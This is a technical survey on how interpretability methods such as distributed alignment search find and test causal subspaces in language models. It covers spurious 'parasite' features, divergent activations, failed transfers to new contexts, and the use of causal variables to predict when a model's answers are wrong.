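Some relationships are hard to break because they come from what the network has learned. A language model probably represents whether a person is male or female in almost any sentence about people, and it often has to choose between singular and plural verbs. A subspace that combines two such general abilities could transfer widely without being a variable the network uses.

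### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues study subspaces of this kind in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature combines two directions. Activations form two separate clusters along the discriminative direction, according to the value of some feature. A large enough shift along the steering direction changes the output predictably. The network does not use the discriminative direction to control the steering direction, but the alignment map links them, so a swap reads a value from the first and writes a change along the second. The illusion Makelov and colleagues described is a special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected from the output and the steering direction is dormant. More generally, the network may use both directions for unrelated purposes.

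The main example is a rule that no competent model follows, in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. The rule predicts "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter".

Two coordinates are enough to show how a map can make this rule appear to work. Let the gender coordinate be −1 for men and 1 for women, and let the number coordinate be −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The network outputs "are" if the number coordinate is positive. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). An invertible linear map allows the swap

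h = b + (r · (s − b)) w

which measures the difference between source and base along r and adds it along w. The only restriction is that r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), a swap from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2 × (1, 1) to the base. The result is (1, 1), and the network outputs "are".

Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, which forces r and w to be the same direction. The best direction here lies halfway between gender and number, and it moves the number coordinate by only half the difference in gender, from −1 to 0, which is not enough for the swap to succeed. If the gender clusters were at −3 and 3, the same direction would move the number coordinate to 2, and the swap would succeed.

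Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can do this whenever

gap / spread > (maximum + threshold) / (2 × separation)

Separation is how far each cluster lies from zero along the discriminative direction, and spread is how much activations vary along it within a cluster. The other terms describe the steering direction. The threshold is how far from zero an activation must be to determine the output, the maximum is the furthest that natural activations lie from zero, and the gap is the smallest distance between natural activations and the threshold. The condition ensures that swaps between clusters are strong enough to change the output and that swaps within a cluster are not. Rotations can't amplify a difference, so they need a limit on the spread and a separation greater than the maximum plus the threshold.

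The proofs also assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer when nobody intervenes, which is false for the gender rule. If both prompts are about a woman, the rule predicts "are", but the swap changes almost nothing and the network outputs "is". The researchers trained their maps to leave the output unchanged on such pairs, so the experiment tests only part of the rule. Checking the network's ordinary answers would be enough to reject the rule, without running a swap.

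### How well do linear maps find them?

Sutter and colleagues compared a rotation with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates. The extra step has only three adjustable numbers, but it lets the swap read along one direction and write along another. In Pythia-1B, they trained both maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Odds scores for the gender rule were high across layers with the flexible map and lower but still substantial with the rotation.

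In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the flexible map and 2.03 with the rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better, at 2.53 against 2.46. A score of 2.5 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form over the other form by about 12, though the predicted form may still have been less likely. The flexible map scored 4.3 on real number agreement in Pythia-1B. So ordinary DAS can also produce a sizeable effect for a rule that the model doesn't follow. The researchers leave open whether rotations find parasite features in GPT-2 Medium.

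Researchers do look for the carried digit in addition, unlike the gender rule, which no one would seriously propose. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but ordinary DAS had done poorly at finding the carry in the model. With the flexible map, swapping the carry at layer 20 gave the predicted sum on at least 96.6% of held-out problems.

The success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry in this form, because the same kind of map also succeeds with variables that addition does not contain. The researchers trained maps to make the carry change the sum by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, and each reached at least 96.6%. In the version for 7, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 84 instead of 81.

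Two further checks support the same conclusion. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space the map found and recorded the output at each. For real number agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions where the model outputs singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the carry, both groups of prompts lay in a region where the sum stayed the same, and the regions where it changed by ten lay in a perpendicular direction.

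They also removed the two dimensions from the activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If the model relied on these dimensions for the carry, removing them should have caused many more errors, although other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

The case against the carry depends on this evidence because carrying a one and adding ten are related by the rules of arithmetic, unlike gender and verb number. The model may still have a real carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a form that no linear map can isolate.

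### Would a new context expose them?

Most of these tests used held-out items in the same kind of prompt, but one used new vocabulary, and the parasite feature still worked. In that test, Llama 3.1 judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant". Sutter and colleagues trained a map that linked entertainment to positive sentiment and food to negative sentiment, regardless of the adjectives. They then tested it on sentences with different nouns and adjectives, such as "concert", "breakfast" and "impressive". Swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the target label over the other label by about 37.

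The flexible map fitted to a randomly initialized Pythia failed on new names. But a trained model has learned to represent "movie" and "concert" as similar, so a map that can read the topic from one can read it from the other, and the spurious feature generalizes.

None of the experiments changed the sentence template, but the gender feature might well work in a new template too. Boguraev and colleagues found that directions for gender and for number both transfer between languages. If both directions transfer, their combination could as well. The combination might still fail if the scale changed, but a researcher can't count on that. In the two-coordinate example, the swap always moves the number coordinate by 2, which would be too little if singular subjects were at −4 in the new context.

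A better test might keep the variable but change the output it should affect. For example, one could ask the model whether the last digits of 27 and 64 add up to more than 9, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. A direction that only shifts an upcoming sum by ten has no obvious reason to turn "Yes" into "No", so success would be much stronger evidence that the subspace represents the variable. Failure would be less informative, since the model might answer this question without the variable it uses for sums.

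### Activations that no prompt produces

A spurious subspace can also pass the test by creating activations that the network never produces on its own. Grant and colleagues call such activations divergent and show that swaps almost inevitably produce them. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this. Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in three popular intervention methods, including Boundless DAS on the Price Tagging game. Divergence alone doesn't show that a subspace is spurious, because swaps of real variables also cause it.

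They therefore distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless if later layers ignore the change, or if only the side of a decision boundary matters and the new activation stays on the intended side. For instance, if a network uses only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 1 with 3 may create a combination that no prompt produces, but the computation doesn't change. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind, and the pathway affects the output. Whether this matters depends on the claim being made, since someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway produces it.

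One of Grant and colleagues' examples shows how such a swap can look like confirmation. A network outputs the sign of

h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2

and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input. These two coordinates cancel, so only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. Let one input be (1, 1, 1, 1), with a positive output, and another be (3, 3, −1, −1), with a negative one. Swapping only h₂ from the second into the first gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. Swapping it the other way gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Both swaps produce the source's answer, although h₂ has no net effect in ordinary use. The result would transfer to any context where h₂ remains 1 for positive inputs and 3 for negative ones. The researchers think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

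In another example, only some changes of context reveal the problem. An intervention changes the answer from B to A, as intended, but it does so by activating a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. This unit and a context signal k both contribute to the score of a third answer, C. After the intervention, A scores 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5, so the answer switches to C once k exceeds 0.75. On natural inputs, C wins only when k exceeds 1.25. Testing a context with k at 1 would therefore expose the intervention, but testing only contexts with k below 0.75 would not, however many were tested. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and note that nobody can check every context.

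### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

Instead of searching for the context that reveals a hidden pathway, one can train the alignment map to avoid divergence. Grant and colleagues do this with a counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each swap, they collect natural activations from prompts that already have the variable values that the swap should produce, and average them to get a target h*. For the first Price Tagging pair, a suitable prompt would keep the base's amount of 1.50 and upper bound of 7.50 but have a lower bound below the amount, say 1.00. If h is the activation after the swap, the loss is

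½‖h − h*‖² − ½ cos(h, h*)

The auxiliary loss has one term that penalizes distance from the target and another that rewards pointing in the same direction. On the Price Tagging game, adding it to the usual DAS loss with a small weight reduced divergence without changing IIA.

A second version compares h and h* only inside the learned subspaces and can replace the DAS loss entirely. The researchers tried it on synthetic activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. They trained each map on eight classes and tested it on a set that included the other two.

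| Training loss | Divergence | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| CL | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

Divergence here is the earth mover's distance, the average distance the swapped activations would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. The CL loss reduced it by more than three quarters, but IIA had almost no room to improve. In a harder test, the researchers trained on four closely spaced classes and tested on four widely spaced ones, and also did the reverse. IIA on the unseen classes was again higher with the CL loss. Accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of divergence.

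These results support reducing divergence, but only in a simple setting where the researchers knew the true dimensions. The loss also penalizes harmless divergence, and it requires natural examples with the right combination of values. The existing data for the Price Tagging game contained so few such examples that the researchers had to generate prompts. No natural examples exist for some combinations, such as a city in both Japan and Europe.

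It is also unclear whether the loss would prevent parasite features. In the two-coordinate example, the swap gives (1, 1), which is the activation for "the women". Checking only whether the network ever produces this activation would therefore not reveal a problem. The first version of the loss would reveal it, because it compares the result with the activation for "the woman", (1, −1), which has the right gender and is 2 away. The second version would miss it if gender were the only variable in the algorithm, because it compares only the gender values given by the map, which are the same for both activations. Neither paper tests this.

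### Subspaces that select an answer word

A subspace close to the output may do little more than raise the probability of a particular next word. It can still score perfectly if the hypothesized variable always determines that word. In number agreement, for example, a plural source always predicts "are", so a direction that only raises the probability of "are" would pass on any new nouns, names or sentence openings that keep the same verbs. The model does use such a direction, but the direction represents the predicted verb rather than the subject's number.

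Changing the answer words tests for this, as in the True/False check on Alpaca, where agreement was weakest near the output. However, "Yes" and "True" are both affirmative, and a single direction might make affirmative words in general more likely. A stricter test would reverse the instruction, so that "No" means the price is acceptable, or use arbitrary labels such as "cat" and "dog".

Multiple-choice questions can separate the variable from the answer word without a new instruction. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) looked for the position of the right option in Gemma 2 2B. Suppose the base labels its options X, C, P and A, and the source labels them K, B, Q and D. If the source's right answer is the fourth option, swapping the position should produce "A", whereas swapping the answer word would produce "D". On 44 pairs where these predictions differed,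 swapping a DAS subspace produced the base's label at the source's correct position 77.3% of the time and the source's own label 5.3% of the time. The model gave the source's label 6.8% of the time even without a swap, so there is no sign that the subspace carries the answer word.

The researchers then froze the subspaces and changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every learned subspace scored 100%. When only the source used digits, the subspaces scored between 92.4% and 95.8%. When the base used digits, they scored between 45.3% and 49.3%, even though the model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The score with no swap was about 32%.

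The control makes it unlikely that a push towards a letter caused that drop. When Muratore and Mathis copied the whole activation vector from a letter-labelled source into a digit-labelled base, the model output the source's letter on 44% of pairs, so the vector at that site does contain the answer word. In a related test with a lowercase source and an uppercase base, no learned subspace ever produced the source's lowercase letter. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the subspaces encode the position independently of the source's labels, but that the model doesn't rely on them alone when the options are labelled with digits.

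### Looking beyond the top answer

Every route to a false positive relies on IIA comparing only final answers. As Muratore and Mathis point out, the score uses only the output that the algorithm predicts after a swap. Their own method therefore replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. It then learns a subspace whose swaps give the base the source's probabilities for those answers. With the same amount of data and training, it performs about as well as DAS.

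This lets us compare whole probability distributions as well as top answers. If the source run is 60% confident in the second option and 30% in the third, swapping the model's own variable should reproduce that uncertainty, along with any mistakes. Muratore and Mathis tested this with Gemma 2 2B on school science questions, where the model answered about 80% of the training set correctly. They trained some subspaces on the model's own probabilities and others on the correct answers.

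| Measure | Trained on the model's probabilities | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark IIA | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| Agreement with the source run's answer | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| The same, when the source run is wrong | 85.9% | 72.1% |
| Distance from the source run's probabilities | 0.020 | 0.090 |

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The subspaces trained on correct answers score slightly better on the benchmark, but the difference is too small to trust given the variation between training runs. The benchmark uses only questions that the model gets right, so it can't distinguish a subspace that carries the model's answer from one that carries the correct answer. Questions that the source run gets wrong can distinguish them, because the two answers differ there.

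It also helps to check for answers other than the candidates being scored. For the carry in Gemma 2 2B, swaps at layer 19 favoured the predicted sum over the alternative in 71.3% of cases, but the model output the predicted sum in only 46.3%. Often it produced a third number. Scoring only two candidate answers, as in the experiments on random Pythia models, would miss this. Muratore and Mathis also measure how much an intervention changes the relative probabilities of words outside the list of candidate answers. These should change little if the intervention affects only one variable.

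In another of their tests, they request an answer without a source prompt, for instance by asking the model to behave as if the fourth option were right. A small controller learns which change inside the subspace should produce each requested answer. When they trained the subspace and controller together, 94.8% of held-out requests succeeded. The same controller achieved 81.7% in a frozen DAS subspace and 83.9% in one built from the activations' main directions of variation without any training on the variable. Success is therefore better evidence of control than of a genuine variable. A parasite feature would probably do well too, since it contains a steering direction by definition.

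Grant and colleagues propose a check on the activation itself. Among inputs that have the intended value, it takes the natural activations closest to the swapped one and finds the part of the swapped activation that they can't account for. It then adds this remainder to many other natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, the divergence counts as harmless. In the gender example, the remainder is the shift from singular to plural, and adding it to "the man" changes "is" to "are". The check would therefore flag the swap, even though the network produces the swapped activation naturally for other prompts.

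## What does a failed transfer show?

Besides accepting some spurious subspaces, the transfer test can reject genuine ones, because a network may hold the same variable in different places for different prompts. A subspace that captures the variable perfectly in the training context may not hold it at all in the test context.

### A genuine subspace that fails

One more coordinate is enough to show this in the earlier three-coordinate network. Let the output now be the sign of

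f + 2d + g

In contexts A and B, g is 0, so nothing changes. In a new context C, f is 0 and g encodes the variable as 1 or −1. As in B, d is 0 and c is unrelated to the variable. The network still answers every prompt correctly, because the sum equals g.

f is 0 in every prompt from C, so swapping it between two of them changes nothing. The output keeps the sign of the base's g, which is correct for the half of pairs in which the source has the same g. The f subspace therefore scores 1.0 in A and 0.5 in C. The spurious (c + d) direction showed the same pattern, scoring 1.0 in A and 0.5 in B.

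The test can even rank the spurious direction above the genuine one, f. Suppose c happens to match g in context C. A swap along (c + d)/√2 then changes the sum from g_b to g_b + c_s − c_b, which equals g_s. The spurious direction now scores 1.0 in C, while f still scores 0.5.

More swaps within A won't help, because both subspaces contribute the same amount to the output there. For example, removing either one from the activations brings the sum to 0. Looking at how each subspace fails is more useful. The table separates pairs where the swap should not change the answer from pairs where it should, with c unrelated to the variable in both contexts.

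| Swap | Source and base have the same value | Source and base differ | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, in context C | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| c + d, in context B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Swapping f in C has no effect, which suggests the variable is stored elsewhere. Swapping c + d in B sometimes changes an answer that it should leave alone, which suggests the subspace holds something else. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a network could reuse f for an unrelated purpose in a new context.

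Another check is to find a subspace that works in the context where transfer failed and test it in A. Swapping f scores 1.0 in both B and A, so one subspace covers both contexts and (c + d) is unnecessary. Swapping g scores 1.0 in C but only 0.5 in A, where g is always 0. Something else must carry the variable in A, and testing the candidates in B shows that f is the better one.

Training on A and C together would avoid the problem, because the direction (f + g)/√2 scores 1.0 in all three contexts.

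### Explanations for a low score

Nobody knows the right coordinates in a real network, so a researcher has to consider each possible explanation for a failed transfer, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What to measure | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The search never found a good subspace | IIA in the training context | Low there too |
| The network fails the task on the new prompts | Task accuracy in the test context | Low, and transfer accuracy recovers on prompts that the network answers correctly |
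| The variable sits at another token or layer | Refitted accuracy at every site | Low at the original site, high at another |
| The variable lies along another direction | Refitted accuracy at the original site | High, but the new subspace fails in the training context |
| The network uses another algorithm | Refitted accuracy for both algorithms | Low everywhere for the original, high for a rival |
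| The original subspace was spurious | Accuracy of the new subspace in the training context | High, so one subspace works in both contexts |

### Was there anything to transfer?

Dalton's study of the carry in Olmo 3 did not find a working subspace, a result that is easy to mistake for a failed transfer. The two subspaces scored only 3.1% and 9.4% on the tuning pairs, which Dalton had used to choose among training runs. They scored 1.6% and 12.5% on the held-out pairs. Dalton writes that neither intervention "transfers reliably" to these problems, but one did slightly better on them than on the tuning pairs.

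The search covered four of the model's 32 layers and two token positions, with three training runs at the best site. The chosen subspaces filled about half of the activation vector, which is a lot for a variable with two values. Other methods didn't do much better. A probe could read the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71 to 74% accuracy, averaged over layers, against 57% for always guessing the more common value, but pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. Dalton notes that the model may spread the carry over many tokens or store it non-linearly, but that the results could equally come from a poor choice of locations, poor optimization or a wrong assumption about the algorithm.

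A more flexible search might have succeeded. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the MIB benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear functions in training. But flexible maps can also fit random networks, so a high score from one would also need to be tested in a new context.

It also helps to run the same search for something that must be present. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and used DAS to look for several partial sums and the complete sum. DAS found the complete sum with perfect accuracy at every layer. If it had missed the complete sum, its failure to find a partial sum would have been little evidence that the partial sum was absent.

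### Can the network still do the task?

Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well, including on the source prompts, before a mechanistic analysis of it means much. Accuracy can differ a lot between similar tasks. Gemma 2 2B answers all their multiple-choice questions about coloured objects correctly, but only 59% of the harder science questions. A subspace for the position of the right answer could transfer perfectly from the first task to the second and still score far below 1.0.

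A transfer can fail because a change of format makes the network worse at the task itself. The final version of Olmo 3 got 85.9% of Dalton's ordinary additions right but only 56.3% when a vertical bar separated the digits, although the two sets contained different sums. Testing only on prompts that the network answers correctly rules out this explanation.

### The wrong place

A second run in the Price Tagging tutorial by Wu, Du and Pimentel trains a subspace for "bracket identity" at token 81 and tests it at token 75, where it scores 0.68. This score is almost no evidence about whether the model uses the algorithm.

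A network can also store a variable in more than one location. The tutorial uses subspaces for the boundary check at tokens 75 and 80, and when the researchers gave the two sites contradictory values, the model followed the earlier one. They caution that this needs more tests. Makelov and colleagues note more generally that overwriting a real feature may do nothing if the network also stores it elsewhere, or if backup components become active. If a network relies more on one copy in a new context, swapping only the other will fail, but swapping both together would reveal the duplication.

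### Another direction

The effect of a change in direction depends on the angle. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves this for probes in a simple setting. A probe that learns to distinguish squares from circles among red objects works on blue objects only to the extent that the shape directions for red and blue objects align. If the directions are at right angles, the probe is useless, and if they are opposite, it gives the wrong answers. A swap would still work with opposite directions, because it copies the source's value along a line regardless of which way the line points. At 45 degrees, a swap would have half its full effect.

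In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) measured such a change in Gemma 4 12B, which accepts text and images. They used DAS to learn a 22-dimensional subspace for the answer to an arithmetic problem in each of four contexts: addition and subtraction, each presented as text or as a picture of the text. They tested only on problems that the model solves in both forms, and scored each frozen subspace on a scale from 0 for a random subspace to 100% for one learned in the test context. Frozen subspaces recovered 77.3% of the effect when only the operation changed, but 53.2% when only the form changed.

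The researchers then learned a rotation and a scaling factor to convert changes in one subspace into changes in the other. Applying the converted changes in the test context's own subspace recovered 91.4% of the effect on held-out problems. Rotation alone recovered 71.8%, and scaling alone 0.6%.

Random rotations failed, but the learned ones worked and could be combined. When both the form and the operation changed, applying a rotation learned for one change and then a rotation learned for the other recovered 79.9%, almost as much as the 80.7% from a rotation learned directly. A rotation in 22 dimensions has 231 adjustable numbers, which might be enough to match any two subspaces, but arbitrary fits would be unlikely to combine so well. The model seems to arrange numbers in much the same way in text and images but along different directions, which the 53.2% alone would not have shown.

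### Another method for other inputs

The network may also solve the task differently on the new prompts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found this in questions such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier work on lists of two or three such statements had found that models look up the answer by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* used lists of up to 20 statements and pairs of prompts designed so that different mechanisms predict different answers.

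In one pair, the base prompt lists "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt lists "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. If the swap transfers the position of the source's answer, which is second, the model should answer "jam". If it transfers the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it transfers a pointer to the source's answer, the model should answer "pie". If the swap has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

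In Gemma 2 2B, position determined the answer at the start and end of a 20-item list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where names and pointers mattered more. The researchers swapped whole activation vectors, but a frozen subspace for position would probably show the same pattern. It could score well on short lists and badly on long ones even though the model does use position in short lists.

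The model still uses position in the middle of a list. Many of the remaining answers came from statements near the predicted one, and IIA counts these near misses as failures. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore combined all three mechanisms and let position favour a range of neighbouring statements. This combination predicted probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone, pointing to exactly one statement, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every statement as equally likely.

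### Finding where an algorithm holds

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined their mechanisms using an approach from Pîslar and colleagues, who assign different inputs to different algorithms. For every pair of inputs, they swap in both directions and record how many of the two swaps succeed. A greedy search then assigns each algorithm as many inputs as possible while keeping IIA among them above a chosen threshold. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps.

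They applied this to a GPT-2 Small trained on logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 80%, each algorithm alone covered all of them.

These percentages can make the results look better than they are. The search scores only swaps between inputs in the same group, so two groups containing 50% and 25% of the inputs would give 75% coverage but include only 31% of all pairs. A greedy search will also find some inputs that work well together even if the failures are random. It is therefore important to check whether the grouping predicts success on new inputs.

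In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, find an alignment, and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The first example is a GPT-2 Small trained to compute "(p and q) or r". DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. In one bucket of inputs, "p and q" was always false, so the answer was r. In the other, "p and q" was always true, so the answer was true regardless of r. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace holds r rather than the answer.

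The score fits this explanation well. If p, q and r are each true half of the time, a subspace for r succeeds whenever "p and q" has the same value in both inputs, which is 62.5% of pairs. It also succeeds on half of the other pairs, for an expected IIA of 0.81. In a training context where "p and q" was always false, the subspace would score 1.0 when tested as the answer variable, but lower in other contexts. The transfer failure would be real, but the subspace would still hold a variable that the network uses, although that variable would be mislabeled.

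Li and colleagues also reproduced the result about position, using lists of ten statements in Gemma 2 2B. Only 24% of all pairs were linked. A classifier that selected the first three positions and the last raised IIA to 90%. Another classifier, which used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents activations as a large set of features with only a few active at once), raised it to 98%. These results are informative because the selected prompts ask about different positions, so a swap with no effect would usually fail.

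The third example is weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, a subspace for the language of a city had a held-out IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% within each of two buckets, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would also succeed. The 98% therefore doesn't show that the subspace represents language even for those cities. A researcher who divides a failed transfer into buckets needs a new floor for each one.

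## Do subspaces found in one setting predict behaviour in another?

A frozen subspace can fail on new prompts because the model gets those prompts wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use this to predict whether a model's answer to a new prompt is right, without an answer key for the new prompts. They learn a subspace on prompts that the model answers correctly, then check whether it still works on the new prompt.

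The method assumes that a consistently correct model has a systematic solution, and that an answer it reaches another way is probably wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying training dynamics, similarly proposes that any interpretability explanation that identifies a real mechanism should predict when a model will generalize and when it will fail.

### Counterfactual simulation

The first method uses verified prompts, which the model is known to answer correctly. Huang and Tao's group used DAS to learn a subspace from 10,000 pairs of these prompts. To judge a new prompt, they run the model on it and record its answer and the subspace's contents. They then insert those contents while the model processes each of several verified prompts, and measure how often it gives the answer it gave to the new prompt. In these interchange interventions, the new prompt is the source and the verified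 prompts are the bases.

Suppose the task is to name a city's country, and the new prompt first lists two cities in Suriname as examples. It then asks about Cusco, and the model answers "Peru". The researchers insert the country value from this prompt into verified prompts about Paris, Lagos, Osaka and Toronto. If the probabilities of "Peru" are then 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.75, the score is

(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.85

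Another new prompt asks about Lyon, and the model answers "Suriname", perhaps because it copied the examples. Inserting this prompt's country value gives "Suriname" probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.03, for a score of 0.05. The method therefore ranks "Peru" as much more likely to be right than "Suriname".

Despite the low score, the model may well have computed Lyon's country correctly and then not used it. In that case, the subspace would hold "France", and the four verified prompts would now produce "France".

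Averaging over several verified prompts reduces the influence of everything outside the subspace, since a single prompt might make a particular answer more or less likely for unrelated reasons. Huang and colleagues either average the log probabilities over the first few words of the output or measure the share of verified prompts that give the expected answer. The second method needs a rule for recognizing the answer in the output.

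The Price Tagging game has two variables, the lower-bound check and the upper-bound check, so it needs two swaps. If the model answers "Yes" to the new prompt, both checks should be true. The researchers insert each check from the new prompt into a verified prompt where only that check fails, and both answers should change from "No" to "Yes". If the model answers "No", they insert each check into a verified prompt with the answer "Yes", and one of the swaps should change the answer to "No".

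### Value probing

In the second method, the researchers train a linear classifier on the verified prompts to read the variable's value from the subspace, and use the probability of the most likely value as the score. This needs no swaps once DAS has found the subspace. If the variable is the position of a name, a new prompt with probabilities of 0.96 for "first" and 0.04 for "second" gets a score of 0.96. A prompt closer to the boundary between the two values, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, gets 0.55.

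Huang and colleagues expected low scores both for activations near a boundary and for those outside the region that familiar prompts occupy. But with two values, a linear classifier becomes more confident the further an activation lies from the boundary, so a very unusual activation can score higher than any normal one. Value probing also can't detect when a model has clearly computed the wrong value.

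### Five tasks

The researchers tested both methods mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Besides Price Tagging and the two-name task, they used country questions from RAVEL and exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. In the fifth task, UnlearnHP, the model is instructed to act as if it knows nothing about Harry Potter, and a user asks which book a passage comes from. An answer counts as correct if it doesn't reveal the book or its author.

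One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it gives its own output. Another was a linear classifier trained on activations from prompts labelled right or wrong. These activations came either from the last token or from places with no role in the hypothesized algorithm.

The measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table shows results on familiar prompts, using the version of counterfactual simulation that counts expected answers.

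| Task | Variable | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price Tagging | The two boundary checks | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Two names | Position of the name | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| RAVEL | Country of the city | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.603 |
| MMLU | Position of the answer | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| UnlearnHP | Whether to refuse | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |

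On these prompts there is little reason to prefer the causal methods, except in the two-name task. The order changes when the prompts do.

| Change | Model's accuracy | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price Tagging: lira signs for dollar signs | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Price Tagging: typos | 96% → 80% | 0.840 | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| Two names: ancient Chinese poets | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
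| Two names: new wording | 98% → 71% | 0.749 | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| RAVEL: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| RAVEL: different example cities | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU: options called "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | 65% → 60% | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| MMLU: an extra option, "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
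| UnlearnHP: new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation beats every baseline in eight of the ten settings. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. This must mean percentage points of AUC-ROC, because counterfactual simulation averages 0.862 and the best single baseline, the model's confidence in its first few words, averages 0.723.

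The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Averaging the best baseline in each row gives 0.798, which leaves a gain of 6.4 points, mostly from the lira signs and the Chinese names. This comparison is too harsh, since nobody knows in advance which baseline will do best. The gain from counterfactual simulation also shrinks when there is no rule for recognizing answers. The version that uses only the first few words averages 0.810, which is 8.7 points above the same single baseline.

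Part of the benefit comes from the location the classifier reads. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers averages 0.714 when it reads the last token and 0.781 when it reads the causal variable. In MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is at the last token and the two classifiers score almost the same, so only the other three tasks can show an advantage for the causal location.

The clearest evidence for robustness comes from varying the example cities in RAVEL. The model got 89% of countries right with two Vietnamese cities as examples, but only 72% with two cities in Suriname. (The 78% in the table seems to be a slip, since the AUC-ROC scores in that row are those for Suriname.) The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739 between these two cases, while counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested.

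### What this adds to the transfer test

These results suggest a way to tell whether transfer accuracy drops because of the model's own errors or a bad subspace. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 new prompts correctly, and a frozen subspace also works for 70 of the 100. If the subspace fails on exactly the 30 prompts that the model gets wrong, AUC-ROC is 1.0 and the subspace still works for every prompt the model answers correctly. If the 30 failures are spread evenly, with 21 among the correct answers and 9 among the wrong ones, AUC-ROC is 0.5 and the model's errors don't explain the failures.

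Prediction can also expose a spurious subspace. In the earlier toy network, c always matches the variable f in context A but not in context B. Inserting the (c + d) direction from a B prompt into an A prompt makes the output follow the B prompt's c. That output differs from the network's own answer on about half of the B prompts. Since the network's answers are all correct, these differences would be false alarms, which swapping f instead would avoid.

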